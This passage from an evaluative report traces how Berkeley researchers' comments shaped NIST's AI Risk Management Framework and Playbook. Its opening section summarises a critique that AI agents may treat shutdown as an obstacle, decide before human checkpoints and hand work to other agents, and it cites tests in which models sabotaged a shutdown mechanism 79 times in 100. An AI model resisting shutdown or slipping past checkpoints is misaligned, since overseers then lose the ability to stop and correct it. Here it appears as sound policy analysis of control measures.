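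In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argued that the Profile's recommended controls assume away the condition they are meant to address. It still considered the Profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, and agreed that developers should treat agents as untrusted. But it argued that human checkpoints work only if an agent acts in separate steps that someone can review. An agent may instead search, fetch data, delegate work and revise the result in one continuous process, and make the important decisions before any checkpoint. A shutdown command may also fail, because the agent may treat it as an obstacle to its goal, and stopping one agent doesn't stop others to which it has already passed work. Permissions fixed in advance may not keep up with an agent whose tasks keep changing.

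The Berkeley researchers had conceded part of this. According to PPC Land, they acknowledged that many existing frameworks focus mainly on models and may be inadequate for agents, that agents may do too much too fast for people to review directly, and that methods for measuring deception and unexpected behavior are underdeveloped. They also cited tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

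The objection about checkpoints seems overstated, since checkpoints can control an agent before it acts, for example by checking its plan or requiring approval before it contacts anyone. The objection about shutdown is stronger. The researchers tell developers to prevent agents from evading shutdown, but neither account describes a method that would work against an agent actively trying to do so. Stanford Law School's writer promotes their own set of 48 controls, including ways to contain and reverse an agent's actions, but gives no test results for them. Developers who follow either set would still need to test it on their own agents.

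### Other work

The group has also written about narrower questions. In 2024 Barrett and four colleagues published *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, a framework for assessing abilities that could be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. In 2025 the initiative published recommendations on thresholds for intolerable risk, which the general-purpose Profile largely leaves to each developer. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's grants paid for either publication.

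## Did the work change policy or practice?

The Berkeley researchers probably changed some of the wording of NIST's AI RMF, and NIST cites their 2022 guidance in the accompanying Playbook. They are less likely to be the reason the framework mentions catastrophic risk, because other groups asked NIST for the same thing and its first passage on the subject closely follows a comment from one of those groups. The evidence that any company changed its practices is much weaker.

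Claims of influence can rest on very different kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. The researchers sent comments to an agency. Anyone can do that.
2. The agency cited their work, so somebody there knew of it and thought it worth reading.
3. An official document contains text like theirs. This counts for more if the wording is unusual and nobody else suggested it.
4. Officials or company staff say that they used the work.
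5. A developer acts differently because of it, for example by delaying a release.

### The 2021 comment and the concept paper

NIST asked the public for ideas about its AI Risk Management Framework on July 29, 2021, the same month as Open Philanthropy's first grants for the Berkeley work. Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) replied with a long list of recommendations in *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The template gave a deadline of August 19, but the researchers later dated their submission to September, about two months after the grants. They asked NIST to keep looking at harms to society as a whole and to include global catastrophic risks among them. Three of the six people who signed worked at the AI Security Initiative, and the others worked at two other Berkeley groups.

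NIST's next document, the *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, published on December 13, 2021, cited unlikely but very harmful effects as an example of what makes AI risks hard to manage. It also called for attention to catastrophic risks and to the alignment of more powerful systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information* contains almost the same passage as NIST's concept paper. Both describe effects "characterized as being long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", and both recommend "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems". NIST's staff seem to have copied the passage and toned it down, dropping "existential" from the institute's phrase "catastrophic or even existential risks" and adding "costly outcomes". This is strong evidence that the institute influenced NIST, so Berkeley can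 take little credit for the passage, even though the order of events makes its comment look successful.

Berkeley's influence on NIST's concept paper is clearest in the advice on who should look for risks. The researchers had recommended a diverse, multidisciplinary team "representing multiple departments of the organization" and a diverse set of outsiders. NIST recommended both in the same order and kept the quoted phrase unchanged. The corresponding part of version 1.0, Map 1.2, is worded differently but still calls for varied backgrounds and expertise.

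NIST didn't accept everything that Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute agreed on. Both wanted NIST to treat a system's generality (how many different tasks it can do) as a factor in whether people should trust it. Barrett and colleagues were still proposing this in February 2023, a month after version 1.0 came out.

### The drafts of 2022

In April, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that the March 17 draft had no clear equivalent of the earlier passage on catastrophic risk, although it gave some examples of systemic and long-term harm. They asked NIST to restore the passage, in full if necessary. They also argued that there was a precedent, because NIST's guide to assessing information security risks already included a rating for "catastrophic" effects.

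Others shared this concern. *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, from CSER at the University of Cambridge, had asked NIST to keep the same wording. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, commented on the March draft and asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society. Chaudhari's paper, *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, called for making such risks a central element of the framework.

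The second draft, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) dates to August 18, 2022, was firmer about systems that present the highest risk, for example because severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present. It said their development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until the risks are low enough. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), sent in September, quoted this passage and asked NIST to keep it. NIST kept the instruction in version 1.0.

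NIST wrote the passage before the September comment, so the comment can't be its source. It may have helped keep the passage in, if anyone was trying to remove it. The researchers' earlier work may have contributed more. In April they asked NIST to encourage organizations to consider "entirely avoiding" systems with unacceptable risks, and in June they posted their guidance on catastrophic risk.

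But the April comment doesn't contain the phrase about ceasing safely, and NIST had been considering the idea for months. In the concept paper, its staff had listed stopping development as a possible decision, and in the March draft they asked whether an organization should build a system at all. So the passage is what the Berkeley group wanted, but it is weaker evidence of the group's influence than the sentence about diverse teams.

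The passage may not restrain companies much either, since NIST also stated in the second draft that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

### Smaller requests

The researchers seem to have had more success with smaller requests. In their September comment, they praised NIST for several improvements in the second draft, some of which match their April requests.

| Date | What the researchers asked for | What NIST did |
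|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Qualify or drop the split between "technical" and "socio-technical" characteristics of trustworthy AI | Dropped it in the second draft |
| April 2022 | Make clear where environmental harm belongs | Listed it under harm to a system in the second draft |
| April 2022 | Consider suppliers and third-party software in every function | Did so in the second draft |
| April 2022 | Give examples of risk thresholds | Told companies in the Playbook to set a maximum, but gave no examples under Map 1.5 |
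| September 2022 | Make other beneficial uses a clearer part of Map 1.1 | Named "potentially beneficial uses" there in version 1.0 |
| September 2022 | Cite the 2022 guidance under Map 1.1 and Map 5.1 | Cited it under Map 5.1 only |
| September 2022 | Add or adapt the guidance's text on misuse and severe harm | Left it out of the suggested actions under both |

These matches make it hard to believe that NIST's staff ignored the comments, but they don't show that the comments caused the changes. NIST received at least 101 responses to its first request for ideas, and other people could easily have raised the same problems with the drafts. Most of the changes also concern subjects that any careful reader might raise, so a match on them is weaker evidence than a match on a distinctive phrase.

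The researchers suggested about two dozen changes in April and many others in September. The table covers only a few of them, so it also doesn't give a success rate. The researchers had to repeat some requests. In April they asked NIST to add "abuse/misuse" to a sentence about the adversarial use of AI models, and they asked again in September because the sentence hadn't changed.

### The citation in the Playbook

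NIST's citation of the guidance is the easiest result to verify. The Playbook's *Map* page lists the guidance as one of five references under Map 5.1, which covers how likely and how large a system's effects may be. The researchers had asked for the citation, and their February 2023 revision of the guidance added a note directing readers who came from Map 1.1 or Map 5.1 to the relevant sections.

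In its suggested actions, NIST advises companies to make their own scale of harm, which could be as simple as red, amber and green. Companies have to follow the reference to find a scale that includes catastrophe and a list of factors that could lead to one. The researchers had offered NIST several pages of text for this part of the Playbook, covering misuse, severe harm to society and human rights. They had also suggested a question for Map 1.1 about what perverse behavior a system's objectives might encourage. NIST didn't include the question in its suggested actions there, but still asks companies to consider "unanticipated purposes", as it did in the draft.

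The 2022 guidance was meant mainly to give NIST text it could copy, but NIST copied little of it on this page. NIST does recommend the guidance to its readers, a real but modest result. That may be temporary, because NIST is revising version 1.0 and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the citation and the passage about ceasing development could both change.

### How much credit do the grants deserve?

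The groups that pressed NIST on catastrophic risk were in contact with one another. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute commented on drafts of the Berkeley guidance. In the September 2022 comment, the Berkeley researchers used a list from Mallah and the institute of ways that harms to society can build up, such as small harms that accumulate or many copies of a system making the same bad decision.

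The Cambridge researchers described foundation models as "increasingly multi-purpose or general-purpose", a phrase the Berkeley researchers also used repeatedly. Both groups quoted the same sentence from a US Chamber of Commerce submission, about risks that nobody can measure. They had probably read each other's work or exchanged notes.

This makes it very hard to divide the credit. NIST may have paid more attention because several groups with relevant expertise asked for the same thing, in which case each group, including Berkeley, deserves some credit. But NIST might also have written much the same framework if any one of them had not asked. The concept paper is the best test because its wording shows whom NIST was following on catastrophic risk, and it suggests that NIST would have taken the same approach to that topic without Berkeley's comment.

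Open Philanthropy funded the 2022 guidance, so it has a good claim to part of the credit for the Playbook citation. Its credit for the comments is less certain, because the initiative existed before the grants and half of the people who signed the first comment worked elsewhere at Berkeley. The signers would probably have sent some comment without the grants.

The grants may have made more difference to how long the researchers kept commenting. They commented on NIST's plans in September 2021 and in January, April and September 2022, while also writing the guidance. The later comments go through NIST's drafts page by page. That is a lot of unpaid work for a university group, and NIST accepted some of the requests only in the later rounds. This is a plausible reason to credit the grants, but it depends on a guess about what the researchers would have done without them.

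### Uptake beyond the AI RMF

The Berkeley researchers proposed a profile for general-purpose models in 2022 and released one in 2023, and NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024. The Berkeley work may not have prompted NIST's, because the White House had ordered NIST to write its profile and the Cambridge researchers had also asked for one on foundation models. Barrett and colleagues also added NIST's recommended actions to version 1.1 of their Profile, so working out who influenced whom from similarities between the two documents requires comparing their earlier versions.

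It is also hard to tell whether the work changed what companies do. The 2022 guidance drew on existing practices at OpenAI and Microsoft, so a company whose safety framework now resembles it may have continued what it was already doing. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave feedback on an earlier version, but that does not show that the guidance changed any decision about a model.

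The researchers checked their guidance against the EU's draft AI Act and cited its concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a later European rule with the same idea could have taken it directly from the act. Authors can also map their own guidance to a law by listing which of its steps fit which legal requirement. This helps companies that want to use both, but it doesn't mean the law's drafters adopted the guidance. Adoption would be clear only if the drafters of the EU's code of practice, or of any other law or standard, said they used the Berkeley work or wrote something distinctive enough to trace back to it.

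The strongest claims about the work's influence come from the grantee. In its 2023 annual report, the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote that the initiative's research "has informed regulation like the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". The framework is voluntary, so it isn't regulation, but "informed" is fair given the citation and the matching text.

CLTC also reported that several companies and government agencies had incorporated Newman's early 2023 guide, *A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, into their AI governance practices, but it names none of them. This would be stronger evidence than anything in the NIST case if the companies had said it themselves and explained what they changed. The claim also doesn't cover the guidance on catastrophic risk or the Profile, and it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's grants paid for any of the Taxonomy.

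CLTC also notes that NIST included the Taxonomy in its online resource center for trustworthy AI, and that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put the Profile in its catalogue of AI tools. These listings help people find the documents but don't show that anyone followed them. CLTC added that "numerous key stakeholders" had endorsed the Profile, again without naming them, but endorsing it takes a company much less work than following all of its steps.

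State governments had more direct contact with the initiative. In Washington State, its staff and the CITRIS Policy Lab were interviewing state employees about generative AI, and their findings were meant to inform the state's guidelines for buying, using and assessing it. CLTC said this built on earlier work with the California Department of Technology. The Washington project could well have affected policy, since the state's technology agency was involved from the start. But it concerned the state's own use of AI, not the catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy's program was about, and CLTC didn't connect it to the grants.

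### Evaluating the grants

Open Philanthropy set no public goals for the grants, so evaluators have to choose their own measure of success. The grants did well if the measure is whether NIST noticed the work. Whether they made a catastrophe less likely is much harder to judge, because that requires evidence that a developer acted differently.

The funder's and grantee's general publications are of little help in answering this question. CLTC uses its annual report to highlight achievements and ask for support, so the report is a poor guide to what failed. Coefficient Giving left standards work out of its 2025 list of successes. It may have thought less of this work than of its other grants, but the list covered only some of its grants.

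Better evidence might be easy to gather. NIST has published the comments it received, so someone could compare all of them with each draft and see which of Berkeley's suggestions were unusual. The Berkeley researchers addressed their comments to Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, who may remember which ones mattered. CLTC could ask each company it counted as a user for permission to name it and for one decision that the guidance changed.
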